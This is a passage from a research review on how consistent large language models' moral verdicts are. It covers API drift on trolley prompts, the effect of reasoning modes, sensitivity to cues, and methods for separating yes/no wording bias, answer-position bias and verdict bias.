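Himmelreich put the original trolley prompt to the same dated version of GPT-4o on March 5 and March 14, 2026. The yes rate fell from 30.3% of 1,000 responses to 14% of 100. If the true rate had still been 30%, a sample of 100 would very rarely have come out that low. In each quarter of the March 5 run, the rate was between 30.0% and 30.4%. Pfeffer and colleagues had obtained a yes rate of 41.5% from the same version with the same prompt and settings.

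The main change was in how often the model gave a clear yes or no. Over the nine days, the share of responses that gave neither answer rose from 49% to 69%. Yes made up 57% of the clear answers in Pfeffer and colleagues' data, 59% in Himmelreich's first session and 45% in the second, but the 45% is based on only 31 answers and is compatible with no change. Himmelreich suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters or other software around the model, but did not record the system fingerprint, a code OpenAI returns with each response that identifies the configuration used.

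*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) found 37 suspected changes of this kind across 189 model services. The researchers sent each service the single letter "x" every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the first token of each response. None of the suspected changes were in OpenAI's 19 services, which included this version of GPT-4o. But the monitoring ended before March 2026, and the letter "x" might not trigger a filter that reacts to talk of killing.

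Drift is easiest to see when a model is undecided. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) proved in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* that, at temperatures close to zero, prompts on which two tokens tie for most likely are extremely sensitive to small changes in a model. Himmelreich used the default temperature of 1, where the effect is milder but still matters. The fall from 30.3% to 14% cut the odds of a yes to about 37% of their earlier value. The same cut would lower a yes rate of 99% only to 97.4%, a change that a sample of 100 could not reliably detect. The near-unanimous verdicts on the trolley problem could therefore hide influences as strong as the one that halved GPT-4o's yes rate, whether from drift or wording.

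Himmelreich collected all of those responses on March 14, so the drift does not explain the differences between prompts. But because of the drift, researchers should not compare wordings tested on different days, even if the model's version name is the same. Researchers also have limited time to repeat the test on GPT-4o, which will shut down on January 14, 2027, according to a thread on OpenAI's community forum.

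### More than reasoning separates the models

The two reasoning-trained models also differed from the non-reasoning models in their safety training. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) explains that the company taught its o-series models, including o3 and o3-mini, the text of its safety policies and trained them to reason about those policies before answering. Earlier methods used such policies only to label training examples. In OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini (2025), GPT-4o refused 34.2% of prompts that testers wrote to elicit harmful output, o1 refused 63.5%, and a near-final version of o3-mini refused 56%. The footbridge refusals could therefore result from training to reason about safety policies, rather than from reasoning itself.

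The small size of o1-mini may also partly explain the utilitarian shift that Pfeffer and colleagues saw in it. With the original trolley prompt, o1-mini, o3-mini and GPT-4o-mini all answered yes at least 99% of the time, although only the first two have reasoning training. In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, which had models choose whom a self-driving car should spare, the full-sized o1 followed GPT-4o's pattern, but o1-mini showed an extreme preference for saving the larger group. The paper gives model size as the likely reason.

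The same objection applies to comparisons of reasoning and conversational models on gambles. Developers can avoid it by training matched models. Yuan and colleagues trained two models with the same architecture and data that differed only in safety training. They warn that their comparison of o3 with GPT-5 is less controlled because those models differ in many ways. Outside researchers rarely have matched pairs, but they can often compare the same model with its thinking mode on and off.

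## Switching reasoning on and off in the same model

Comparing the same model with thinking on and off avoids the differences in size, data and safety training that may separate GPT-4o from o3. But the model keeps its reasoning training when thinking is off, so the comparison measures only the effect of writing out reasoning before the verdict. If reasoning training itself made verdicts steadier, it would do so in both settings, and the comparison would not show that effect.

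The switch also doesn't always turn reasoning fully on or off. The lowest setting on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, "minimal", still allows a little reasoning. A model may skip reasoning even when the setting allows it, as in Huang's low-effort tests of Claude. Both problems make the "on" and "off" conditions more alike, which can hide a real effect of reasoning.

### One hundred scenarios in two modes

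For *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, the independent researcher Sai Sourabh Madur gave five models 100 moral scenarios, three times with thinking on and three times with it off. The prompt asked for a verdict and then a short explanation, so with thinking off the models answered before giving any reasons. Twenty scenarios formed ten pairs of paraphrases. Another thirty formed ten triplets, each repeating one case with a different demographic detail, such as "immigrant" instead of "citizen".

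In the table, arrows show the change from thinking off to thinking on. The last column gives the share of all scenarios where the majority verdict changed.

| Model | Setting | Reasoning tokens per call | Paraphrase pairs with matching verdicts | Triplets with conflicting verdicts | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Off → budget of 1,024 tokens | 33 | 10 → 9 | 1 → 1 | 1% |
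| GPT-5.5 | None → medium | 84 | 9 → 9 | 2 → 1 | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Minimal → low | 532 | 9 → 9 | 1 → 1 | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Off → on | 912 | 10 → 9 | 3 → 1 | 8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Off → on | 2,639 | 10 → 10 | 2 → 1 | 9% |

The amount of thinking varied widely between these models. Qwen wrote the equivalent of several pages per call, while Claude used 33 of its 1,024 permitted tokens, enough for a sentence or two. Claude's 1% is therefore weak evidence that reasoning doesn't change its verdicts. Gemini's 1% is also hard to interpret, because the comparison was between minimal and low thinking.

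Chance probably accounts for some of the changed verdicts, because identical repeats also disagreed on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios, depending on the model and mode. A changed verdict also does not show that a model has become more or less stable. Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Pull or Not to Pull?* that thinking raised the share of "yes" answers to trolley problems by 7 percentage points in both a Qwen and a Gemini model. They took one response per prompt and did not vary the order or wording of the question, so they did not test whether thinking affected stability.

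### What ten pairs can show

Madur concludes that all five models are highly robust to paraphrase, but ten pairs per model are too few to establish this for any one of them. A model that flips on a fifth of all such pairs has a 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, chance of flipping on none of ten, and a 10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹, or about 27%, chance of flipping on exactly one. It would therefore score 9 or 10 out of 10, as all of Madur's models did, about 38% of the time.

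| True flip rate | Chance of 10 out of 10 | Chance of 9 or 10 out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 91% |
| 10% | 35% | 74% |
| 20% | 11% | 38% |
| 30% | 3% | 15% |

The result is more impressive because all five models scored this well, but they judged the same ten pairs. If those pairs had easy verdicts, every model would look robust.

With thinking on, Claude and DeepSeek each had one fewer matching pair. Across the five models, matching pairs fell from 48 out of 50 to 46. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the flip rate from 5% to 10%, a study would need roughly 430 pairs in each mode, or somewhat fewer if it used the same pairs in both. Madur's sample is too small to show whether reasoning makes verdicts more or less sensitive to paraphrase.

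### Which benefits survive correction

The results on demographic triplets look more favourable to reasoning. Inconsistency fell in three models and rose in none, and Madur calls thinking mode "a defensible default" where fairness matters. But the improvement comes from only four triplets across the three models, and Madur reports no significance test for it. Those three models also started with the most inconsistency. If part of it was due to chance, as it may have been, that part would tend to shrink on a second run even without reasoning. Some of the details Madur varied, such as age and criminal history, might also matter morally in some cases, so a conflicting verdict isn't always a mistake.

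In Madur's main statistical result, turning thinking on raised the average number of agreeing pairs of models from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10, on 21 scenarios that divided the models with thinking off. If thinking had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise 2.6% of the time (p = 0.026). However, the study makes about 20 comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold one of 20 would be expected to look significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, lowers it to 0.25%. Madur acknowledges that the result fails this test and a less strict one.

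Another reason for doubt is that Madur selected the 21 scenarios because the models disagreed on them with thinking off, so agreement would probably rise somewhat on any second run. The models agreed completely on the other 79 with thinking off, so agreement there could only fall, and it fell on four. Across all 100 scenarios, agreement rose only from 0.78 to 0.79, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

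No benefit of reasoning in this study was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The changes in the ethical theory that each model named as the basis for its verdicts were not individually significant either. The paraphrase and demographic results are simple counts.

### Cues that favour one option

A paraphrase can push some verdicts one way and others the opposite way. To control the direction, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, compared the plain prompt with two versions of it, one with a short cue favouring one option and one with a matching cue favouring the other.

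The study used three sets of questions. In a triage task, the model chooses which of two groups to save, for example three men or five women. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions such as who was forgetful when the text gives no way of knowing. DailyDilemmas covers everyday conflicts, such as whether an injured footballer should play in a decisive match. The seven cues included a user's preference ("I personally would prefer to save" one group), an emotional appeal, a survey result and three worked examples in which the answer was always the favoured side.

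Across runs with and without reasoning, a cue changed the rate of choosing an option by an average of 15.0 percentage points in triage, 17.7 on BBQ and 12.3 on DailyDilemmas. Rerunning the plain prompt without reasoning changed the rate by only 1.1, 1.7 and 2.5 points, respectively.

The next table shows how reasoning changed the average size of the cues' effects. Only the first three models had a switch for turning reasoning on and off. For Qwen, Blandfort and colleagues compared two separate versions of the model, and for Llama they added an instruction to think step by step.

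| Model | How they added reasoning | Triage, percentage points | Triage, log-odds | BBQ, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Thinking mode | 22 → 22 | 1.42 → 1.46 | 1.00 → 1.84 |
| GPT-5.2 | Thinking mode | 7 → 7 | 0.40 → 0.34 | 0.48 → 0.64 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Thinking mode | 16 → 12 | 1.22 → 0.85 | No reasoning run |
| Qwen3 235B | Separate thinking version | 18 → 18 | 1.56 → 1.11 | 0.86 → 1.24 |
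| Llama 3.3 70B | Step-by-step prompt | 16 → 12 | 1.88 → 0.57 | 0.89 → 0.71 |

Blandfort and colleagues report that reasoning reduced sensitivity to the cues in triage. This holds for four of the five models when sensitivity is measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of choosing an option), but three of the five showed no change in percentage points.

The measures disagree because log-odds give more weight to shifts near 0% or 100%. A rise from 90% to 99% adds 2.40 to the log-odds, while a rise from 50% to 59% adds only 0.36. When no cue was given, the models chose their preferred demographic group 67% of the time without reasoning and 55% with it. Reasoning brought this rate closer to 50% because the models then nearly always saved the larger group, and each demographic group was the larger one equally often. The same shift in percentage points therefore produced a smaller change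 in log-odds with reasoning.

On BBQ, the cues had larger effects with reasoning in three of the four models tested, including both models in which reasoning could be switched on and off. On DailyDilemmas, reasoning did not clearly reduce the cues' effects. These averages combine decreases for some cues with increases for others. Reasoning reduced the effects of user preferences, emotional appeals and role-play by an average of 65% in triage and by between 5% and 26% on BBQ. On both tasks, it more than tripled the effect of the worked examples.

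In their written reasoning, the models often treated the examples as clues to a hidden rule, which may explain the increase. When the examples favoured right-handed people, Grok identified the pattern and tried to find a reason why right-handed people might be worth more. The size of the increase is less certain, because Qwen's thinking version often gave no valid answer after such examples, and Blandfort and colleagues left those responses out. It gave no valid answer 61.3% of the time when the examples favoured the rich and 14.6% of the time when they favoured the poor.

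Reasoning also made cues backfire less often, where backfiring means moving choices away from the option the cue favoured. In triage, 75% of GPT-5.2's significant shifts were backfires without reasoning and 27% with it. Some cues still backfired with reasoning on. For example, GPT-5.2 saved the older group 42% of the time when given no cue, but only 29% when the user expressed a preference for saving old people.

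### When a cue is a reason

A user's preference can be relevant to the verdict as well as a change in presentation. If the injured footballer says that they would prefer the courageous option, an adviser learns what matters to the person who must live with the decision. On BBQ, a user who says "I personally think the answer involves" young people may have seen what happened. Worked examples can also be a legitimate way to tell a model what its user wants. A stranger's wish to save the rich before the poor is a much weaker reason, if it is one at all. A model that gives less weight to user preferences may therefore have become better at triage but worse at advising on everyday dilemmas. Blandfort and colleagues also accept that responding to a user's needs or to credible evidence can be appropriate.

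Another of their experiments comes closer to testing presentation alone. They kept the form of four triage cues but made the content irrelevant. The model read that one group listens to more jazz, instead of reading that people in a survey preferred to save that group. The table shows their results averaged over the four cues, again in log-odds, first without reasoning and then with it.

| Model | Effect of relevant cues | Effect of irrelevant cues |
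|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.87 → 0.98 | 0.71 → 0.18 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.64 → 0.39 | 0.33 → 0.19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.54 → 0.49 | 2.02 → 0.15 |

Irrelevant text had less effect with reasoning in all three models, and the comparison used a real thinking switch for DeepSeek and GPT-5.2. The effect of irrelevant text also fell proportionally more than that of relevant text, as one would expect if reasoning helps a model ignore irrelevant material. The shift in starting points may account for part of the fall, since these figures are also in log-odds.

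Some sensitivity to irrelevant text remained with reasoning on. Adding the false sum "2 * 3 + 4/2 = 111" to the prompt still lowered GPT-5.2's preference for saving the poor by about 11 percentage points.

### The order of the options

Blandfort and colleagues balanced the order of the options, so their averages can't show whether reasoning weakens a model's tendency to favour an option because of its place in the list. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) studied this tendency in dilemmas about honesty, such as whether to correct a manager who praises you for a teammate's work. They measured the probability that open models gave to each option, either immediately or after a set amount of reasoning, from 1 to 64 sentences. The models favoured the option listed last, and longer reasoning generally weakened this bias, though unevenly.

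Reasoning also made the models more honest in nearly every condition, whichever option came last. They already favoured honesty about 80% of the time when they answered without reasoning first, so the smaller order bias may partly reflect more decisive verdicts.

Outside moral questions, step-by-step reasoning can increase sensitivity to option order rather than reduce it. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that it increased the size of the position bias in four small open models making economic choices. The estimate for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.17 to 2.63, while that for Qwen 3 8B changed direction, from 0.31 to −1.14. The paper suggests that the models may be using the reasoning to rationalise the bias.

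Won, Jang and Kim (2026) tested newer models in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*. They posed 18 value dilemmas in Korean 40 times each, swapping the options' labels in half of the runs. They called a dilemma "locked" if the model's more common answer letter stayed the same after the swap, meaning its preferred option had changed.

| Model | Locked dilemmas, reasoning off → on | Calls with reasoning when on |
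|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7 → 4 | 17.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5 → 3 | 83.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 → 1 | 100% |

All three counts fell, but a model with no preference on any dilemma would appear locked on about six of the 18 by chance, so even Opus's seven is not clear evidence of a bias. Opus improved most although it reasoned least. Its count fell by slightly more, from 11 to 7, when the researchers kept reasoning off and switched from Anthropic's command-line program to a direct connection. The method also can't distinguish a preference for a letter from a preference for a place in the list.

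## Separating the answer word, its position and the verdict

Won and colleagues could not tell whether their models were biased towards a letter or a position in the list, and yes/no questions have a similar problem. If a model answers "no" to "Do you approve of killing the leader? Answer yes or no", the answer may reflect a verdict that the killing is wrong, or a bias towards the word "no" or the last option. Repeating the question would measure how often the model answers "no" but would not distinguish between these explanations.

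If a model answers "no" to a question, and again after "approve" is changed to "oppose", that would suggest a bias. But "no" is the last option both times, so the bias could be towards the word or its position.

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that putting questions into a yes/no format also significantly changed models' answers on several tasks outside moral questions, in English, German and Polish.

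In a paper released in July 2026 and later revised, Huang designed a set of prompts to separate these tendencies. The revised study put 20 dilemmas to ten models. Nineteen of the dilemmas came word for word from Cheung and colleagues, who had found the yes-no bias in older chat models. Most of the models ran at several reasoning settings, for a total of 23 configurations and 1,353,104 calls.

### Two numbers from a flip pair

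Let p₊ be the share of answers that endorse the killing when the endorsing answer is "yes", as in "Do you approve?". Let p₋ be the share that endorse it when the endorsing answer is "no", as in "Do you oppose?". Huang combines them in two ways:

stance: z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

bias: b = p₊ − p₋

Both numbers run from −1 to +1. The stance is +1 if the model always endorses the killing and −1 if it never does. The bias equals the share of "yes" answers across the two questions minus the share of "no" answers, so it is positive if the model leans towards "yes" and negative if it leans towards "no".

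| p₊ | p₋ | Stance z | Bias b | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | +0.8 | 0 | Endorses the killing under either verb |
| 30% | 90% | +0.2 | −0.6 | Endorses it slightly more often than not, with a lean towards "no" |
| 5% | 95% | 0 | −0.9 | Says "no" to almost everything |

The model in the last row answers "no" so often that any leaning toward one verdict can hardly affect its answers. Its stance of zero therefore doesn't show that it is neutral.

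### Crossing the verb with the order

To separate the word from its position, Huang asked each question with "yes" listed first and again with "no" listed first. Two verbs and two orders make four versions. The question is always about the option that does more good but breaks a moral rule. The published results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking off imply the following shares of "yes" answers, averaged over the dilemmas.

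| Question | "Yes" listed first | "No" listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Do you approve? | 2% | 14% |
| Do you oppose? | 7% | 38% |

When "yes" came first, the model endorsed the option 2% of the time if endorsing it meant answering "yes" and 93% of the time if it meant answering "no". The bias is therefore 0.02 − 0.93 = −0.91. When "no" came first, the figures were 14% and 62%, for a bias of −0.48.

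If the model were drawn only to the word "no", reversing the order would leave the bias unchanged. If it were drawn only to the last option, reversing the order would turn −0.91 into +0.91. The average of the two measured biases is therefore the word pull, and half the difference between them is the position pull:

word pull = (−0.91 − 0.48) / 2 = −0.70

position pull = (−0.91 + 0.48) / 2 = −0.21

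The effects of the word and its position add up to −0.91, the bias when "yes" comes first. Huang calls this the apparent bias because an ordinary test would find it. About three-quarters of it comes from the word and the rest from the position. The negative position effect means that Sonnet 4.5 favoured the last option, as the models in Yuan and colleagues' study did in dilemmas about honesty. People answering written surveys tend to favour the first option.

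These figures cover only the cases where Sonnet 4.5 followed the instructions. It often failed to give a plain "yes" or "no", especially when "no" came first, and only 42.6% of its sets of four answers were complete. The size of each effect is therefore less certain than its direction.

### Letters instead of yes and no

A model that tends to reject whatever a question proposes would also answer "no" to both verbs, even if it had no bias toward the word "no" itself.

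Huang separated the word from the verdict by asking for a letter, for example "A" for yes or "B" for no. The experiment used eight versions, combining both verbs, both ways of assigning the letters, and both answer orders. A model that always writes "A" gives the affirmative verdict in four of them, and so does a model that always picks the last option. A model that judges consistently answers yes for one verb and no for the other, so it also gives four affirmative verdicts. Any remaining preference for the affirmative verdict is verdict attachment, measured like the bias as the share of affirmative verdicts minus the share of negative ones.

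The table shows results for the eight models that Huang tested with reasoning off. It omits the two Gemini models, which ran only with reasoning on. Because of rounding, the word and position pulls don't always add up exactly to the apparent bias.

| Model | Apparent bias | Word pull | Position pull | Verdict attachment with letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.04 |
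| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.27 | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.32 | −0.23 | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.01 | +0.03 | −0.02 | +0.10 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +0.01 | +0.01 | 0.00 | +0.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" far more often than "yes", but showed almost no preference for the negative verdict when they answered in letters. But letters can introduce their own bias. Sonnet 4.5 favoured "B" over "A" by 0.40, although this estimate comes from only 11 dilemmas.

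GPT-5.6 Luna shows the opposite pattern. An ordinary test would find almost no bias, since −0.08 is too small to distinguish from zero. With letters, however, an attachment of +0.42 means that Luna gave the affirmative verdict 71% of the time, whereas a consistent model would give it 50%. In many cases it must have said that it both approved of and opposed the same act. Survey researchers use the term "acquiescence bias" for a tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes.

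The ordinary test can miss this because "yes" always carries the affirmative verdict, so the measured word pull also includes any verdict attachment. Luna's measured word pull of −0.03 could be the sum of a verdict attachment of +0.42 and a word pull of −0.45, which is towards "no". Balancing answer order would not reveal either effect.

This explanation is plausible but unproven. Huang also used the Chinese words for "yes" and "no" as labels, sometimes with their meanings reversed. Luna's attachment was still +0.36, but it had almost no pull towards either word (+0.02). Either Luna is drawn to the English "no" but not the Chinese one, or its preference for affirming appears mainly when a prompt assigns labels to the answers. The prompts also specified which label stood for "yes", so the model may have been drawn to that word even though it didn't have to write it.

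Luna's attachment was positive with all five pairs of labels that Huang tried, ranging from +0.20 to +0.42. Sonnet 5's was about +0.25 with letters or numerals but −0.10 with plus and minus signs, so a test with only one pair of labels could have given the wrong impression.

The July version of the paper concluded that verdict attachment was close to zero in every frontier model, but its tests did not include Luna or GPT-5.4 mini, two of the three models with the largest attachments in the table.

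### Are "approve" and "oppose" opposites?

The test treats the two verbs as opposites. If they aren't, Luna's two affirmative verdicts might not contradict each other, since someone torn over a dilemma might partly approve and partly oppose. Survey researchers have found that people don't treat "allow" and "forbid" as exact opposites. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes that pair in its tests of language models.

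Huang acknowledges that yes/no answers alone cannot fully distinguish a neutral model from an inconsistent one, but gives two reasons to doubt that neutrality explains the pull towards "no". First, when models answered in their own words, they nearly always committed to one course of action. Second, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini both found nearly all the dilemmas close, yet Sonnet's word pull was −0.70 and GPT's was +0.01. If having no firm view were enough to make a model say "no" to both questions, both models should have done so. Neither reason is much evidence about Luna, which leaned towards affirming.

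In the paper's supplement, Huang tests the assumption more directly by replacing the whole question, as Cheung and colleagues had done, instead of just the verb. In their roommate dilemma, "Do you leave to help?" becomes "Do you stay on the call?". A person can't do both, so two affirmative verdicts would contradict each other. Huang reran three models this way with reasoning off. Arrows in the table run from the result with the verb swapped to the result with the question replaced.

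| Model | Apparent bias | Word pull | Verdict attachment with letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 → −0.94 | −0.40 → −0.58 | +0.04 → −0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 → −0.96 | −0.70 → −0.85 | +0.04 → −0.07 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 → −0.35 | −0.03 → −0.29 | +0.42 → +0.13 |

Luna's attachment fell to between +0.07 and +0.13 with letters, numerals and signs, and none of these values is clearly different from zero. Its apparent bias towards "no" grew from −0.08 to −0.35. Much of the attachment therefore seems to depend on asking about approval and opposition, as does Luna's near-zero score on the ordinary test. The new questions also ask what the model would do rather than what it thinks of an act, so the test cannot show that the verbs alone were responsible.

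Chance is unlikely to explain these changes. When Huang repeated identical prompts 3 to 14 days apart, 14.4% of Luna's individual answers differed, but its average stance moved by only 0.001.

The results from the reworded questions also come closer to explaining the original yes-no bias. Huang paired the closing questions from Cheung and colleagues with questions about the opposite action, either taken from the original study or newly written in the same style. The next table shows the percentage of pairs in which a model answered "no" to both questions, minus the percentage in which it answered "yes" to both.

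| Model | "Answer with yes or no" | "Answer with no or yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94 | 79 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 32 | 33 |

Haiku and Sonnet 4.5 appear equally biased in the usual order, but position matters much more for Haiku. By the same arithmetic, 58 of Haiku's 94 points come from the answer word and 36 from its position, while over 90% of Sonnet 4.5's bias comes from the word. Reversing the order made no real difference to Luna's bias. Cheung and colleagues tested older models that are not in Huang's study, so we can't tell from these results which kind of bias those models had.

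### Ratings as a separate measure of stance

A model that says "no" to almost everything may have no consistent moral view, or it may have one that the yes/no format hides. To find out which, Huang asked the models to rate the moral acceptability of actions, such as killing the leader, from 0 (totally unacceptable) to 10 (totally acceptable). This format has no yes/no answer and no list of options, so the usual biases toward a particular word or position can't arise.

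Ratings can have biases of their own, such as a preference for high numbers. Huang therefore varied four features of the question:

- the scale, either 0 to 10 or 0 to 100
- the direction, with the high end meaning either acceptable or unacceptable
- the wording, which asked whether the act was acceptable, was right or should be done
- the action, either the act itself or its alternative

This gives 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 24 versions. Each rating is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The stance on this scale, θ, is the act's rating minus the alternative's, averaged over the versions. If a model rates killing the leader 3 out of 10 and sparing him 8 out of 10, θ is 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5.

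With reasoning off, a model's θ for a dilemma typically varied by 0.11 to 0.21 across the versions, after allowing for random variation. θ varied much more between dilemmas, covering at least 1.35 of the 2 points between −1 and +1 in every configuration.

Sonnet 4.5 is the clearest case. It said "no" about 95% of the time when the prompt offered "yes or no". But its numerical ratings ranged from −0.95 on one dilemma to +0.67 on another, and varied by only 0.14 across versions. Because it rated the dilemmas so differently, its nearly uniform "no" answers came mostly from the yes/no format.

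The stance z, averaged over the balanced yes/no questions, ranked the dilemmas similarly to θ, with correlations of 0.81 for Sonnet 4.5, 0.88 for Haiku and 0.92 for Luna. A constant shift towards one side would not change these correlations, so they are not evidence that either measure puts the midpoint in the right place.

The ratings also depended somewhat on whether the question used "acceptable", "right" or "should". Across all configurations, this choice accounted for about 45% of the variation between versions. As with Himmelreich's trolley prompts, some of this variation may reflect real differences in meaning.

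### Why 1.35 million answers count as 18 dilemmas

Some models refused to answer two dilemmas about a vet, so Huang based the main results on the other 18. The number of dilemmas limits the precision of these results much more than the number of answers does. A word pull may be strong on a dilemma where the model's verdicts are split and absent on one where it almost always gives the same verdict. A thousand more answers to the same dilemma would measure the pull on that dilemma more precisely, but would add little information about other dilemmas.

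Huang therefore calculated the margins of error by resampling whole dilemmas. A computer draws 18 dilemmas at random from the original 18, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result. It repeats this 20,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. For Luna's attachment of +0.42, the interval runs from +0.27 to +0.58. If its 864 answers had been independent, the margin would have been only about 0.06 either way.

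Even these intervals are a little too narrow. In Huang's simulations, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time. Huang also calculated 276 bias estimates across the 23 configurations without correcting the intervals for the number of comparisons. Of those intervals, 139 excluded zero, when chance alone would produce about 14. Format biases therefore clearly exist, but a small bias in one model could be due to chance.

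A test on ten new dilemmas, five of them about AI systems, suggests that the results extend beyond the original set. Haiku's word pull was −0.49 on the new set and −0.40 on the original set, and its position pull was −0.32 on the new set and −0.33 on the original set.

One bias can also change over time while another stays the same. Huang repeated some prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.6 after seven weeks, with thinking off and the same model name. A measure of the order effect shrank from −0.18 to −0.09, while the gap between the "approve" and "oppose" questions stayed at −0.27. The comparison covers only 11 groups of prompts, so the size of the change is uncertain.

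### Letting the model answer in its own words

If the answer format causes much of the bias, one remedy is to remove the format. Huang asked the models what they would do and told them to state a single course of action in their own words, without a yes, a no or a letter. A second model, the judge, then recorded which option each response chose, or that it chose neither.

This approach depends on the models answering the question, and they rarely avoided it. Judges from two model families, Anthropic's Opus and OpenAI's GPT, recorded the same choice for 97.5% of 23,035 responses from 21 configurations with reasoning on or off. Even Sonnet 4.5 with thinking off committed to a course of action in 1,063 of 1,080 responses.

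The judges also had to choose from a list of labels, so the format could have biased them too, but reversing the order of their options or using neutral labels never turned one choice into the other. The labels probably mattered so little because reading a stated choice is much easier than making one. The judges agreed on 99.3% of the responses that both had scored, and in each of the other 159, one judge recorded a choice and the other recorded none.

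Huang also checked 120 responses without seeing the judges' verdicts, and deliberately included many difficult ones. Huang and the Opus judge agreed on the choice in all 91 cases where both found one. Huang agreed with the judges less often on whether a response made a choice at all, 87.9% of the time with Opus and 78.3% with GPT. Huang suggests sending unclear responses for further review instead of forcing a verdict.

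The choices in free text followed the ratings closely, with a median correlation of 0.87 across the 21 configurations. As before, a high correlation means that the two measures rank the dilemmas similarly, but it could miss a constant lean towards one course of action. Free text removes only the biases that come from the answer format. Huang kept the text of each dilemma fixed, so the experiment does not show whether the models would choose the same action if the story were told differently.

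## What reasoning does to each part of yes-no bias

Huang asked eight of the ten models the same balanced questions at two or more reasoning settings. Comparing the settings shows whether reasoning weakens the word pull, the position pull or verdict attachment, but only if the model actually reasoned.

### Requested and delivered reasoning

At low effort, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 almost never reasoned, so it is hardly informative that neither model's bias clearly changed.

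| Model | Setting | Median reasoning tokens | Calls without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Budget of 8,000 tokens | 639 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Budget of 8,000 tokens | 476 | 9.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Low effort | 0 | 96.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Budget of 8,000 tokens, low effort | 7 | 3.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Maximum effort | 656 | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Low effort | 0 | 99.1% |
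| Claude Opus 5 | Maximum effort | 191 | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | High effort | 161 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | High effort | 229 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | High effort | 65 | 31.6% |

With the same budget of 8,000 tokens, Haiku produced several paragraphs of reasoning and Sonnet 4.6 produced a few words. The amount of reasoning also changed over time under the same model name. At low effort, Sonnet 4.6 reasoned in 59% of a set of matched calls in June 2026 and in none of them by August. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), which tests six cognitive biases, describes its budgets of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens as requested ceilings, so the budgets alone don't show how much a model reasoned.

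Two settings can give different results even when the model barely reasons at either. Sonnet 5 wrote almost no reasoning on the yes/no questions at low effort, yet its average stance was 0.09 higher than with thinking disabled (95% interval 0.03 to 0.17). Chance could explain one such result among the 80 changes that Huang reports for these questions, but the setting may also affect more than reasoning. With thinking off, Sonnet 4.6 refused nearly all of the 480 rating questions about the two vet dilemmas, but it refused none with the 8,000-token budget. Seven tokens of reasoning seem unlikely to explain that difference.

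### Where the bias shrank

The next table shows the results for the seven models that did reason. As before, a negative bias means a lean towards "no", and a negative position pull means a lean towards the last option.

| Model | Setting | Apparent bias | Word pull | Position pull | Verdict attachment with letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Off → 8,000 tokens | −0.91 → −0.22 | −0.70 → −0.15 | −0.21 → −0.07 | +0.04 → −0.09 |
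| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Off → 8,000 tokens | −0.74 → −0.42 | −0.40 → −0.28 | −0.33 → −0.15 | +0.04 → −0.06 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Off → maximum | −0.32 → −0.04 | −0.23 → −0.06 | −0.09 → +0.02 | +0.05 → −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Off → maximum | −0.27 → −0.18 | −0.15 → −0.16 | −0.13 → −0.02 | −0.01 → −0.01 |
| GPT-5.5 | None → low → high | +0.01 → −0.05 → −0.04 | +0.03 → −0.06 → −0.04 | −0.02 → +0.01 → 0.00 | +0.10 → −0.01 → +0.03 |
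| GPT-5.4 mini | None → low → high | +0.01 → +0.19 → +0.11 | +0.01 → +0.18 → +0.10 | 0.00 → +0.01 → +0.01 | +0.22 → +0.32 → +0.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | None → low → high | −0.08 → −0.07 → −0.09 | −0.03 → −0.02 → −0.02 | −0.05 → −0.05 → −0.08 | +0.42 → +0.32 → +0.22 |

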